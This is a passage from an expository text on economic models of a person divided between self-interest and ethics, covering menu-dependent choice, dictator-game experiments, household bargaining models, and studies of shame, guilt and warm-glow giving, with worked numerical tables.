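| Mixing rule | Keep all or give $2 | Give $2 or give $5 | Keep all or give $5 | All three options |
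|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, λ = 0.6 | give $2 | give $2 | give $5 | give $2 |
| λ = 0.6 if keeping all is possible, otherwise 0 | give $2 | give $5 | give $5 | give $2 |
| E removes its worst option, then S chooses | give $2 | give $5 | give $5 | give $2 |
| S decides 70% of the time, E 30% | keep all 70%, give $2 30% | give $2 70%, give $5 30% | keep all 70%, give $5 30% | keep all 70%, give $5 30% |

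**A weight that depends on the menu.** The person in the second row gives $5 when the only alternative is to give $2. When they can also keep everything, they give $2. No single utility function over splits of the money can explain this, since it would have to rank giving $5 above giving $2 on one menu and below it on the other.

A 2007 experiment by the economist John List found a change of this kind. He gave both players $5 and gave one of them another $5, which that player could share in steps of 50 cents. In this version, 71 per cent of the players with the extra money gave something and the median gift was $1. When he also allowed them to take $1 from the other player, only 35 per cent gave anything and the median gift was zero.

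Under a single utility function over splits, adding an option can change the choices only of people who pick that option. Anyone who stopped giving when taking became possible would therefore have to start taking. About 36 per cent of the subjects would then have to like taking $1 best, giving something next, and simply keeping their own money less than either. More plausibly, the option to take made keeping everything seem less selfish. But an economist who assumes a single utility function can account for that by letting W depend on whether an act is the meanest one available, much as Isaac does for the guest who avoids the largest slice of cake.

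Some menu-dependent rules leave no trace in choices like these. Suppose a person pays a psychological cost for resisting temptation, equal to the gap in S between the most tempting option on the menu and the one they choose:

E(z) − [max S − S(z)] = E(z) + S(z) − max S

The last term is the same for every option on the menu, so the person maximises E + S. (The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer designed this model for people who can also choose their menu in advance, and the last term does affect that choice.) If the disutility of self-denial grows faster than the gap, as in several later models, a more tempting option makes each further dollar harder to give up. The person then gives less when taking becomes possible, as List's subjects did.

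*Torn between want and should* (Borah and Garg, 2020) models a person whose "should-self" first removes the option it considers worst from the menu. The "want-self" then picks its favourite from what is left. In the paper's example, a dieter who can have a small cola or none has none. If a large cola is also on offer, the should-self removes that instead, and the dieter has the small one. The third row of the table shows the same behaviour with money.

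When there are only two options, the want-self has nothing left to decide, so choices from pairs reveal E's full ranking. The pairs in the table show that E ranks giving $5 first, giving $2 second and keeping everything last. Choices from larger menus then reveal S. The person gives $2 when all three options are available, so S ranks giving $2 above giving $5.

The one thing that choices never reveal is where S ranks the option that E puts last, because the person removes it from every menu. In the table that option is keeping everything, which is exactly what S likes best. Borah and Garg prove that this gap is the only one, and that three conditions on choices are enough to test the model:

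- An option that loses to every other option on a menu in pairwise choices is never the choice from that menu.
- Pairwise choices never go round in a circle.
- If the person chooses A from a menu with B on it, they don't choose B from another menu with A on it, unless the choice record leaves open that they had struck out the rejected option as the worst.

These results hold only if the person chooses in this way. The fixed-weight person in the first row also meets all three conditions, because anyone with a single ranking does. Their E ranks giving $5 first, but they give $2 because S counts too. An analyst who applied the model to them would infer E from the pairs and wrongly conclude that they think giving $2 is better than giving $5. The analyst would likewise conclude that someone who always keeps everything has ethics that favour keeping everything.

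Removing a single option also cannot explain List's results, where the person could choose among many gifts. Borah and Garg therefore allow the should-self to remove several of the options it ranks worst. Someone who removes gifts of zero and 50 cents gives $1. If taking money is also possible and they remove only that option, they give nothing. These choices match the medians in List's two versions. With this extra freedom, choices still reveal E completely but reveal much less about S.

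The person who removes options and the person whose weight depends on the menu make the same choices on the three two-option menus and the one three-option menu. Their choices differ on a menu where they can give $2, give $5 or take $1, but can't keep exactly $10. The person who removes options rules out taking and gives $2, while the person whose weight depends on the menu still has λ = 0 and gives $5.

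**Random switching.** *Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2016) studies a person who follows one ranking with a fixed probability and another ranking the rest of the time. One suggested application is a conflict between a normative and a selfish way of deciding. The last row of the table shows the most distinctive result. The person gives $2 on 30 per cent of occasions when the alternative is to keep everything, and on 70 per cent when the alternative is to give $5. When all three options are available, they never give $2, because it is not first in either ranking. A person who puts fixed weights on the two utilities and makes small random errors would often choose it as a compromise.

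Manzini and Mariotti show that three conditions characterise this behaviour when the two probabilities differ:

- Adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more likely.
- If the person chooses an option with the same probability from two menus, they choose it with that probability from the combined menu.
- If the probabilities from the two menus differ and both are below 1, the person never chooses the option from the combined menu.

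When the choices meet these conditions, they determine both rankings uniquely. Choices made 70 per cent of the time belong to one ranking, and those made 30 per cent of the time belong to the other. This method fails with a 50:50 split, because two preferences that each appear half the time could belong to the same ranking or to opposite ones. The percentages also don't show which ranking is the ethical one, so an analyst has to decide that from what the rankings favour.

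If the probabilities themselves depend on the menu, the exact percentages are no longer meaningful, but the person still never gives $2 when all three options are available. Allowing many rankings is a bigger problem, because it can make their probabilities impossible to recover. *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2024) shows that a model whose probabilities are recoverable can include only a fraction of the possible rankings, and that this fraction falls rapidly towards zero as the number of options grows.

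The data have to come from one person choosing repeatedly, because a population in which 70 per cent of people always follow S and 30 per cent always follow E gives the same totals as one in which each person follows S 70 per cent of the time and E the rest. But people who remember their last answer may just give it again when the choice is repeated.

**A weight that depends on past giving.** In Margolis's two-self model, the selfish self gains weight as a person gives away a larger share of their resources. In the $10 example, the best gift is 5(1 − λ) dollars, so someone who starts with λ = 0.2 gives $4. If that raises λ to 0.4, they give $3 when the experimenter unexpectedly hands them another $10 to share. A person should therefore give less from the same menu after a larger earlier gift.

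To see this, an experimenter has to assign the earlier chance to give by lottery, because generous people tend to give more on both occasions. Even then, a single utility function may fit the choices. Suppose someone cares about the money they keep from each pot, x, and gets a warm glow from the total they have given that day, with W = ln x + ⅔ ln(total given). This person also gives $4 the first time and $1.60 the second.

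An analyst who sees only yearly totals cannot detect Margolis's rule. For any combination of money kept and money given, the rule determines how much good another dollar must do before the person will give it. If that amount rises as the person gives more, some single utility function of the two totals has exactly the same trade-offs. A record of each year's giving at different prices would then pass GARP, even though the weight changes during the year.

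### How many selves an analyst allows

All of these rules have two selves. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, ask what an analyst can test if the number of selves is unknown. They consider rules that combine the selves' utilities differently depending on the menu. Such a rule might give more influence to whichever self has the most at stake. They prove that even an analyst who knows the rule completely typically cannot use choices to refute the model unless the number of selves is limited.

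The proof links the number of selves to the number of "mistakes", meaning cases in which removing an option the person hadn't chosen changes their choice. The person in the second row of the table makes one mistake, because they switch from giving $2 to giving $5 when they can no longer keep everything. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), shows that under one further assumption about the rule, explaining each mistake almost never takes more than five selves. Someone with three mistakes might need about fifteen. An analyst who is willing to add selves can therefore explain almost anyone's choices.

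The theorem doesn't cover a weighted sum with fixed weights. Such a sum is one function W, whether it combines the utilities of two selves or twenty, so one reversal refutes it.

Limiting the number of selves to two makes the model testable again, but only if the analyst also limits the mixing rule. To see why, give four options these utilities:

| Option | S | E | A value of λ at which it is best |
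|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 0.6 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |

Each option beats the other three at some value of λ, so at that value it also beats the other options on any smaller menu that includes it. If λ can take any value on each menu, these two utilities can explain every possible set of choices.

With four options there are 11 menus of two or more, and 20,736 possible patterns of choosing one option from each menu. A single ranking without ties allows 24 of these patterns. Borah and Garg's basic rule, with one option struck out each time, allows 144. A model with two selves allows all 20,736 if the weight between them can vary freely with the menu. If a person's choices matched one of the 120 patterns that Borah and Garg's rule adds to the single ranking, that would be real evidence for the rule, because it excludes most patterns.

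### Two selves as a household

Economists who study families have faced a similar problem for decades. They can see what a couple buys but not who wanted it. In the *collective model* of the household, developed by the economist Pierre-André Chiappori, a couple acts as if it maximised

μ(p, m)·U₁ + (1 − μ(p, m))·U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the partners' utilities and the bargaining weight μ can depend on prices p and the couple's income m. If the weight were fixed, the couple would act like one person. Because the weight can move, their purchases may show that there are two of them.

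The test examines how purchases respond to prices. Suppose the price of oranges rises slightly and the buyer receives just enough extra income to afford the old basket. If the buyer has a single utility function, the change in apples bought equals the change in oranges bought when the price of apples rises by the same amount and income is adjusted in the same way. Economists call this *Slutsky symmetry*.

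In a couple, a price change also shifts the bargaining weight. Let sᵢⱼ be the compensated effect of the price of good j on purchases of good i. Martin Browning and Chiappori showed in 1998 that, for a couple,

sᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + uᵢvⱼ

Here σᵢⱼ is the symmetric part, which is the response if the weight stayed fixed. vⱼ measures how much the price of good j changes the weight, and uᵢ measures how much the weight changes purchases of good i. Since every price affects the weight, and only the weight produces the extra part of the response, that part is the product of uᵢ and vⱼ. A matrix of such products has *rank one*, so the couple's response matrix must be the sum of a symmetric matrix and a rank-one matrix.

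To use this, an analyst measures the asymmetry between each pair of goods, mᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − sⱼᵢ. With five goods, the budget determines the fifth purchase from the other four, which leaves six asymmetries. The collective model requires that

m₁₂m₃₄ − m₁₃m₂₄ + m₁₄m₂₃ = 0

With four goods, only three asymmetries are left, and any three numbers fit the model, so the test needs at least five goods. Browning and Chiappori applied it to Canadian spending surveys. They rejected Slutsky symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and they did not reject symmetry plus rank one for couples.

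The choices of a person divided between S and E would show the same pattern if λ changed with prices and income. But a dictator game has only two goods, the chooser's money and the stranger's, which is too few to detect the pattern. The published version of *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007) adds budgets with three people, but three goods are still too few. An experiment would need about five uses of the money, such as cash for the chooser, a treat for the chooser and gifts to three different causes.

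Even if a person's Slutsky matrix is symmetric plus rank one, they may have only one utility function. Someone with a single utility function may judge the quality of wine by its price, or feel that a gift counts for more when it is expensive. If prices change a single attitude of this kind, and the attitude changes what the person buys, their Slutsky matrix will also be symmetric plus rank one. When the test is applied to couples, the analyst at least knows that the household contains two people.

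The collective model also assumes that the couple never chooses a basket when both partners would prefer another one they could afford. A weighted sum of S and E meets this condition, but two selves who act separately may not. In Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025), *Allocation among multiple selves*, for example, a central "Ego" divides a person's resources between an impulsive self and a cooler one, and each self then spends its own share. Each chooses a more extreme bundle than it would if it controlled all the resources, to offset what the other will buy.

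Detecting two selves is also easier than recovering each one's preferences. In *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* (2009), Chiappori and Ivar Ekeland proved that a household's purchases do not, in general, reveal its members' preferences. They do in almost all cases if, for each member, there is at least one good that member doesn't consume. For a couple, these goods might be men's and women's clothes. If only one partner wears dresses, the analyst can learn something about that partner's share from changes in spending on dresses.

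For one person, the corresponding condition is that S must ignore at least one good and E must ignore another. S ignores the stranger's money if self-interest is purely selfish, but not if the person feels what Sen called sympathy. It is harder to find a good that E ignores. Harsanyi's impartial E counts the chooser as one of the people affected, so everything that benefits the chooser matters to E. The condition would hold for someone whose ethics concern only other people, or who enjoys some luxury and thinks enjoying it has no moral value. An analyst can check who wears the dresses by asking the couple or looking in the wardrobe. But whether a person's E ignores a luxury is a fact about E, and the analyst would have to learn it from something other than the purchases.

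Browning and Chiappori also derived a test that doesn't rely on prices, using circumstances that affect a couple's bargaining weight but not their tastes or total budget, such as which partner receives the income. Because they act only through the weight, these circumstances must all shift purchases in the same proportions. Suppose being watched and being reminded of a past promise both affect giving only by changing λ. If being watched makes a person give $1 more to a local charity and $2 more to a distant one, then a reminder that adds 50 cents to the local gift should add about $1 to the distant one. A reminder that added 50 cents to each would have changed something other than λ, such as S or E.

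## Letting people choose which options they will face

Two people who always give the same amount when asked for money may feel very differently about being asked. One would have crossed the street to avoid the request, and the other is glad of the chance to give. Their choices from the menu of possible gifts are identical, so an analyst can tell them apart only by letting them choose between menus, for example by offering a way to avoid the request.

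### Paying to leave a dictator game

In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes gave players in a $10 dictator game the chance to leave with $9. If a player left, the other person got nothing and never learned there had been money to share. About a third of the players left.

Neither pure selfishness nor pure altruism can explain leaving with $9. A selfish player would stay and keep all $10. An altruist would rather stay, keep $9 and give the recipient $1, since the altruist has $9 either way and the recipient is better off. Someone who dislikes inequality would also rather give that dollar away than lose it. If W increases with each person's money, it can't rank $9 for the player and nothing for the recipient above every split of the $10.

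When the recipient would never know about the game even if the player stayed, only 1 of 24 players left. So the players who paid $1 to leave when the recipient would otherwise find out were avoiding something that depended on the recipient knowing, such as the shame of keeping the money from someone who knew about it. An economist can still describe these players with a single utility function by letting W depend on what the recipient knows. But that doesn't show how much of an ordinary gift comes from this concern and how much the person would have given anyway.

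### A private ranking and a norm

Dillenberger and Sadowski (2012), in *Ashamed to be selfish*, model a person who chooses in two stages. The person first picks a menu in private, and then picks an allocation from that menu while the recipient watches. Leaving the dictator game amounts to picking a menu with only one allocation on it. In private, the person values a menu A at

V(A) = max over a in A of [u(a) − g(φ(a), max φ)]

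Here u is the person's private ranking of allocations, and φ is a norm that ranks them by fairness. The function g is shame, which depends on the φ values of the chosen allocation and of the fairest allocation on the menu.

To see how this works with numbers, let a₁ be the chooser's money and a₂ the recipient's, and suppose that

u = 2a₁ and φ = (a₁ + 1)(a₂ + 1)

The chooser doesn't privately care about the recipient. The norm, φ, adds 1 to each payoff and multiplies the results, so it favours an equal split. Shame is the highest available φ minus the φ of the chosen split. With a $10 pot, the highest φ is 36.

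| Split (chooser, recipient) | Private value u | Norm φ | Shame | Value after shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | 20 | 11 | 25 | −5 |
| $9, $1 | 18 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| $8, $2 | 16 | 27 | 9 | 7 |
| $7, $3 | 14 | 32 | 4 | 10 |
| $6, $4 | 12 | 35 | 1 | 11 |
| $5, $5 | 10 | 36 | 0 | 10 |

This person gives $4, and the menu is worth 11 to them. Leaving with $9 is worth 18, because a menu with a single allocation offers no fairer option that they would be ashamed to reject. They would leave for any amount above $5.50, since 2 × 5.50 = 11.

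The gift itself shows none of this. When shame is a simple shortfall, the value of an option is

u(a) − [max φ − φ(a)] = u(a) + φ(a) − max φ

As with temptation, the last term is the same for every option, so the person chooses whatever has the highest u + φ. An altruist who feels no shame and whose private ranking is W = u + φ would choose as this person does from every menu. Any other way of dividing u + φ into a private ranking and a norm fits equally well, just as it did for S and E under a fixed weight, so choices from menus give no information about the norm. *Ashamed to be Selfish, Second Version* (2008), an earlier draft of the paper, identifies a condition under which shame can look like altruism if the experimenter records only the second choice, the one from the menu.

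These people all give $4 if they stay, but they differ in how much they must be paid to leave. The ashamed person leaves for anything above $5.50. The altruist with W = u + φ values the game at 47 and would want at least $15.33. A person whose private ranking is u + ½φ, and who feels half as much shame, would want at least $11.40.

Choices between menus also reveal how the norm ranks particular allocations. Suppose the ashamed person's menu has only one option, $9 for themselves and nothing for the recipient, which is worth 18. If the experimenter adds an equal split, the person can keep $9 and feel shame of 26, or take $5, which is worth 10. The menu's value falls to 10, which shows that φ ranks the equal split above the original allocation. If the experimenter had instead added $8 for the person and nothing for the recipient, the menu would still be worth 18, because φ ranks that allocation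 below the original one.

This identifies how φ ranks allocations, but φ and g themselves are not unique. For example, doubling every value of φ and halving the shame per point changes no choice.

It would also be a mistake to read u as S and φ as E. The private ranking equals self-interest only if the person is selfish in private, as in the example. If they would also give when nobody was watching, u is a single function W of the usual kind, and dividing it into S and E is as hard as it was before. The norm could be E, but it could also be the person's idea of what the recipient thinks is fair. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping the money may still be ashamed to do it in front of a stranger. (Researchers can also ask people about norms directly.)

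### Putting numbers on altruism, pride, shame and temptation

Saito (2015), in *Impure Altruism and Impure Selfishness*, uses the same two stages but a more restrictive formula, in which every force is a number. With one recipient and utility that is linear in money, the value of a menu is

V(A) = max over (x, y) in A of [α₁x + y + β₁α₁(max x − x) − β_S(max y − y)]

where max x is the most the chooser could have kept and max y is the most the recipient could have received. The term with β_S is shame, which grows with what the recipient loses. The term with β₁ depends on what the chooser gives up. If β₁ is positive, the person takes pride in the sacrifice, and if it is negative, the person has to resist a temptation to be selfish.

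A private choice between two single allocations involves none of these feelings. The person just compares α₁x + y, so the stranger's dollar counts 1/α₁ as much as their own. When choosing from a menu in public, the person maximises

(1 − β₁)α₁x + (1 + β_S)y

and the stranger's dollar counts (1 + β_S)/((1 − β₁)α₁) as much as their own. Take someone with α₁ = 2, β₁ = 0 and β_S = 0.5. In private they act on x + 0.5y, and they give only if the stranger gets more than $2 for each dollar given. In public they act on x + 0.75y and give if the stranger gets more than $1.33. An analyst who saw only the public choices would describe this person as a plain altruist with a weight of 0.75 on the stranger.

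Comparing private and public choices corrects the weight from 0.75 to 0.5, but it doesn't show why the person is more generous in public. Pride of β₁ = ⅓ with no shame would also raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.75. To separate pride from shame, the analyst needs to know how much the person values the menu. Suppose an experimenter multiplies gifts by 1.5 and lets the chooser either keep $10 or turn it into $15 for the stranger. The last column shows the smallest amount the chooser would accept, with nothing for the stranger, to avoid the decision.

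| Person | α₁ | β₁ | β_S | Weight on stranger in private | Weight in public | Public choice | Leaves for more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain altruist | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | give | $11.25 |
| Ashamed | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | give | $7.50 |
| Proud | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | give | $10.83 |
| Ashamed and tempted | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | keep | $6.25 |

The ashamed and proud people make the same private choices between single allocations and the same public choices from every menu. But the ashamed person would give up $2.50 to avoid the decision, while the proud person would turn down $10 to make it. In the last row, shame and temptation cancel out, so the person's public choices match their private ones. An analyst who compared only these choices would conclude that being watched had no effect on this person, although they would accept a smaller payment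 to leave than anyone else in the table.

Small changes to options that the person does not choose reveal the two β's separately. If the proud person could keep $11 instead of $10, they still give, but their price for leaving rises by 33 cents, which is β₁. The ashamed person's price stays the same. If the gift that the ashamed and tempted person turns down is worth $16 to the stranger instead of $15, their price falls by 25 cents, which is β_S/α₁.

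Saito proves that the α's and both β's are unique, and that u, the curve for money, is unique up to its zero point and unit. An analyst normally can't learn this much from a weighted sum, because λ depends on how S and E are scaled. Saito's weights have a fixed scale because he values everyone's money by the chooser's own curve u. This assumption is close to the earlier one that s = e, and it fails in the same way if the chooser thinks a poor recipient needs the money more. Saito notes that data on the recipients' own preferences would let an analyst use a separate curve for each person's money.

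The formula is also too rigid for some known behaviour. It assumes that public choices maximise a fixed sum, so removing an unchosen option never changes what a person does. This doesn't fit List's subjects, who gave less when they could also take money. The formula also excludes people who dislike inequality as such, although Saito has an extension that allows for them. And since β₁ has only one sign, the formula can't represent a person who feels both pride and temptation. Saito replies that only the net effect matters for choice. Dillenberger and Sadowski's more general shame model can allow for inequality aversion and for choices that change when an option disappears, but it doesn't give unique numbers.

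Saito reports that his model also fits the finding from the exit experiments that people who give a little or a lot tend to stay, while those who give moderate amounts leave. This is plausible if small donors feel little shame and large donors want to give, so that moderate donors are the ones who give reluctantly.

### Wanting the selfish option to be there

The proud person in the table prefers a choice between keeping and giving to either option alone. Evren and Minardi (2011), in *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to be Selfish*, build a theory of warm glow on this preference. They argue that people value a generous act for its own sake only when they are free to do otherwise. If x is the allocation the person chooses, x₁ is the person's own share and max y₁ is the most they could have kept, a menu is worth

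V(A) = max over x in A of U(x, max y₁ − x₁)

where U never falls, and may rise, as the sacrifice max y₁ − x₁ grows. In Andreoni's version of warm glow, the pleasure depends on the amount given. Evren and Minardi show that their version produces Andreoni's behaviour as a special case.

The main claim for menu choices is that they separate three motives that can produce the same gift. A person who enjoys giving prefers a menu with more selfish options, even if they never choose them. A pure altruist doesn't care about options they won't choose. A person who gives to avoid feeling bad prefers a menu with fewer generous options, so that they can keep the money without feeling bad.

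The distinction matters for policy. Suppose the government taxes people and gives the money to those they already give to, and they cut their own gifts by the same amount, leaving everyone with the same money as before. The altruist is no worse off, the person who enjoys giving loses that pleasure, and the reluctant giver may be relieved. Taxes on selfish behaviour can also reduce warm glow. If the proud person in the table had to pay $3 for keeping the money, they would still give, but they would sacrifice $7 instead of $10, and the least they would accept to leave would fall from $10.83 to $9.83.

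Government spending replaces only part of private donations, at most about half according to the evidence Saito cites. A person who cared only about the final allocation would instead cut their gifts dollar for dollar. Saito shows that his model predicts partial replacement if pride is stronger than shame (β₁ > β_S).

Evren and Minardi also give an example in which the choice of menu is an ordinary economic decision. People save in one period and leave a bequest in the next. For any given amount of savings, altruists and warm-glow givers leave the same bequest, but they save different amounts because they value the later choice differently. An analyst could therefore use savings records to tell the two groups apart.

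A person may both enjoy giving and feel ashamed to refuse. Their choice between a large menu and a small one then shows only which feeling is stronger. To tell the feelings apart, the analyst has to change the most selfish and most generous options separately, as in the example with the two β's.

Hashidate, Kawamura and colleagues (2024), in *Impure motivations in social preferences*, ran laboratory experiments in France and Japan in which people chose between menus of allocations for themselves and another participant. They interpreted a preference for smaller menus as a sign of negative feelings such as guilt, and a preference for larger menus as a sign of positive feelings such as pride. They also varied how public the later choice would be. In both countries these feelings had an important effect on which menus people chose, and the negative ones seemed stronger. If that holds more widely,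 many people who give in dictator games would have preferred not to play.

### A warning on the doorknob

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, gave people a way to avoid a real request. In 2008 their solicitors visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago to collect for either a well-liked local children's hospital or an out-of-state hurricane research centre that few residents knew. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier, giving the hour of the visit. A third group found the same flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

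If people mostly want to give, a flyer should bring more of them to the door, and the box should make no difference. If they mostly give because refusing someone face to face is unpleasant, the flyer should keep them away, and the box should keep even more of them away. The table combines the changes for both charities, after controlling for the solicitor, place and time. The first column is for the hospital.

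| Share of households that | No flyer | Change with flyer | Change with flyer and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the door | 41% | −3.9 points | −9.7 points |
| give anything | 7% | −0.1 points | −2.0 points |
| give $10 or less | 4% | −0.3 points | −1.9 points |
| give more than $10 | 2% | +0.2 points | no change |

The flyer alone led fewer people to answer the door but barely changed the number of gifts. DellaVigna and colleagues' explanation is that some givers stayed in to give, offsetting others who stayed away to avoid giving. When the flyer included a box to tick to decline the visit, 10 to 12 per cent of households ticked it. Giving fell by more than a quarter, and almost all of the lost gifts were small. Only one household gave by mail or online, though people who cared about the charity but missed the visit could easily have done so.

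The evidence on giving is weaker than the evidence on opening the door. Without the controls, 7.9 per cent of households with the box gave to the hospital, compared with 6.8 per cent of households without a flyer. With the controls, the drop in giving is statistically significant for the two charities together, but not for the hospital alone. The model also predicts that people who still open the door after a flyer will be more likely to give. With the box, they were slightly less likely to give, although the difference could be due to chance.

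To estimate the size of the two motives, DellaVigna and colleagues give each person a utility of the form

−g + a·v(g) − s(g)

where g is the gift, a·v(g) is the value the person gets from giving it, and s(g) is social pressure. (The first term is the cost of the gift, in the linear version that they estimate.) The pressure is greatest for a refusal, falls steadily as the gift grows, and disappears at $10, an amount at which many gifts cluster. A person who isn't at home feels no pressure.

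The flyers show how many people avoid the door, but putting a dollar value on that avoidance requires knowing how much people will change their plans for money. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with about 11,900 households, in which surveyors offered $0, $5 or $10 for a survey of five or ten minutes. Knowing how many people a given payment brings to the door lets the researchers convert the number who avoid a fund-raiser into a cost in dollars.

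They estimate that refusing a solicitor costs a person $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the unfamiliar charity. About three quarters of the people visited had no altruism towards the charities. Spread over $10, the hospital's $3.75 comes to 37.5 cents for each dollar the person doesn't give. That is too little to make someone with no interest in the hospital give a dollar, so such a person refuses and feels bad. The pressure turns people into donors if they value giving the first dollar at between 62.5 cents and $1, because they have some wish to give but not enough to do it unasked.

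About half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. On average, a visit for the hospital made a household worse off by $1.10 and raised 24 cents after costs. To make up for the loss, the hospital would have to produce at least $1.10 of benefit with those 24 cents.

These estimates separate wanting to give from disliking refusal, but they don't separate S from E. The term a·v(g) covers concern for the charity's patients, the pleasure of giving and any prestige from it, and DellaVigna and colleagues say they did not design the experiment to tell these apart. The results also concern gifts to a stranger at the door. People who gave nothing there may have given to other charities for other reasons.

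### Two readings of a ticked box

DellaVigna and colleagues treat a ticked box as evidence that the visit would have made the person worse off. Noor and Ren (2022), in *Temptation and Guilt*, point out that the person might instead believe they should give but be tempted not to. Ticking the box lets them keep their money without a solicitor there to remind them of their own standards. In that case, a visit would have helped them do what they think is right.

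In Noor and Ren's model, avoiding guilt is also something to feel guilty about. A person who crosses the street to avoid a charity collector breaks the same standard as one who refuses the collector. Noor and Ren conclude that the wish to avoid guilt can't be part of the person's ethical ranking, and treat it as a temptation. Both the person's ethical view and the temptation then apply to menus as well as to gifts.

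Suppose a woman's ethical ranking u assigns 6 to donating and 0 to not donating, while the temptation v assigns 0 to donating and 5 to not donating. If a collector asks her, she chooses the option with the higher sum u + v, so she donates, by 6 to 5. Resisting the temptation lowers her utility by 5, so by her own ethical standard being asked is worth 6 − 5 = 1. Taking a side street with no collector is worth 0.

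But the side street is more tempting, because there she can keep her money without guilt. Say its pull is 5 and that of the collector's street is 2. On the day, the side street scores 0 + 5 = 5 and the collector's street scores 1 + 2 = 3, so she takes the side street. Anyone who sees this will mistake her for one of the ashamed people in Dillenberger and Sadowski's model. Yet meeting the collector would make her better off by her own standards, while it would make the ashamed person worse off.

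The guilty woman and the ashamed person would choose differently if they had to decide long enough in advance. Noor and Ren add an earlier stage, in which the person chooses which menus will be available later. At this stage the temptation is too far away to have any effect. The guilty woman would choose a route that passes the collector and has no side street, while the ashamed person would still want to avoid the collector.

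This method needs a choice unaffected by temptation, and Noor and Ren recognize that their own argument makes one hard to find. If crossing the street to avoid a collector causes guilt, so should planning a route without collectors, and so should every earlier plan to avoid them. They therefore assume that temptation weakens the further ahead people plan, so plans made early enough come close to the person's ethical ranking. Experiments that delay payment rest on a similar idea. The households near Chicago had only one day's notice, so the boxes they ticked are consistent with either account. Noor and Ren leave the question of which is right to future research.

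Whether people avoid a request also depends on what they think others do. *Norms and Emotions* (Saruya and Yagasaki, 2025) distinguishes what people think others usually do from what they think others admire. The option that seems most common becomes a reference point. People feel shame when they choose something less admired than that option, and pride when they choose something more admired.

Suppose someone values keeping $10 at 3 and giving it away at 0, and thinks giving is 4 points more admirable. Each point of shame subtracts 1, and each point of pride adds 0.5. The table shows three sets of beliefs.

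| What the person believes | Value of keeping | Value of giving | Choice if asked | Prefers to be asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours don't give | 3 | 2 | keep | indifferent |
| Neighbours give | −1 | 0 | give | no |
| Neighbours don't give, but giving is more admirable by 7 points | 3 | 3.5 | give | yes |

Not being asked is worth 3 in every row. The person gives in the second and third rows, but would pay to avoid the request in one and to receive it in the other. A campaign that tells people how generous their neighbours are could therefore raise gifts from those who answer the door while leading others not to answer. Saruya and Yagasaki say that their model can explain a similar laboratory result from 2021. In that experiment, news of others' large donations raised gifts when people heard it after agreeing to take part, but made them less likely to take part when they heard it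 before.

Choices between menus can also reveal the reference point. If a person gives $10 whether or not they are free to refuse, but strictly prefers to have that freedom, then they must be measuring themselves against refusing. The analyst doesn't have to assume that the person is right about the neighbours. But in the first two rows, changing only the person's belief about the neighbours moves them from indifference to avoiding the request. So an analyst who learns that people in one neighbourhood dislike being asked can't assume the same about people in the next.

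### What private choice and foresight add

All of these two-stage models of shame assume that the menu choice is private. If the recipient knew that the person could have chosen a different menu, avoiding the request would be as shameful as refusing it. Dana, Cain and Dawes kept the choice private by telling the recipient nothing when a player left. A ticked box on a front door is not fully private, since the solicitor sees it and the neighbours might. Some people who wanted to avoid the request may have been too embarrassed to tick the box, in which case the experiment undercounts them.

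Privacy removes shame but not guilt, which a person can feel even when nobody else knows what they did. Saito sets guilt aside because the two stages can't isolate a feeling that is present in both, so his private weight of 0.5 on the stranger may include guilt as well as altruism. The omission could be large. According to PsyPost's *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt not shame motivates generosity*, 60 per cent of participants made the generous choice when they knew its consequences, but only 41 per cent did when they could avoid knowing them. Being observed made almost no difference.

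This need not contradict the exit experiment, where players stopped leaving once the recipient could not know about the game, because the two studies changed different things. A dictator whose recipient knows about the game has a particular person to disappoint, while participants in the 20-country study could avoid learning whether they would disappoint anyone. People seem to avoid both kinds of knowledge, so an analyst who lets them avoid only one will miss those who would have avoided the other.

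The models also assume that people foresee how they will feel. A person who doesn't expect to be ashamed will see no reason to leave the game, and then give $4 once the recipient is watching. Their menu choices look like those of someone who feels no shame. Saito's result can be used to detect this, because his parameters come entirely from private choices but predict public ones. If someone's menu choices imply β₁ = β_S = 0, they should give the stranger's dollar the same weight in public as in private. If that weight instead rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in public, the person either failed to foresee their feelings or doesn't fit the model.

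## Varying whether, when and before whom a choice takes effect

An experimenter who can't observe S and E separately can try to strengthen or weaken one of them and see how choices change. In the earlier example with S = x, a move from W = x + 0.4y to W = x + 0.7y fitted several ethical utilities because the experimenter didn't know how far λ had moved. If the experimenter knows that the change halved the ratio λ/(1 − λ) and left E unchanged, the only utility of the form x + ky that fits is E = x + 2.8y, with λ falling from 0.86 to 0.75.

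Economists call the assumption that the change did not affect E an *exclusion restriction*, and a small violation can cause a large error. Suppose the person believes in equal concern, E = x + y, and λ is 0.6. The change halves the ratio, but it also makes the stranger seem slightly more deserving, so E becomes x + 1.22y. The new choices again fit W = x + 0.7y. The analyst concludes that the person thinks a stranger's dollar matters almost three times as much as their own, when they originally thought the two mattered equally.

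The most drastic change is to remove the other person. Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, compare how someone values a game against another player with how they value the same gamble against chance, with the same money at stake for themselves. They define the difference as the person's social utility. This subtraction requires a common scale, which they have to assume. Even then, the difference includes E along with everything else the other player's presence adds, such as envy.

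### Decisions that may go into the shredder

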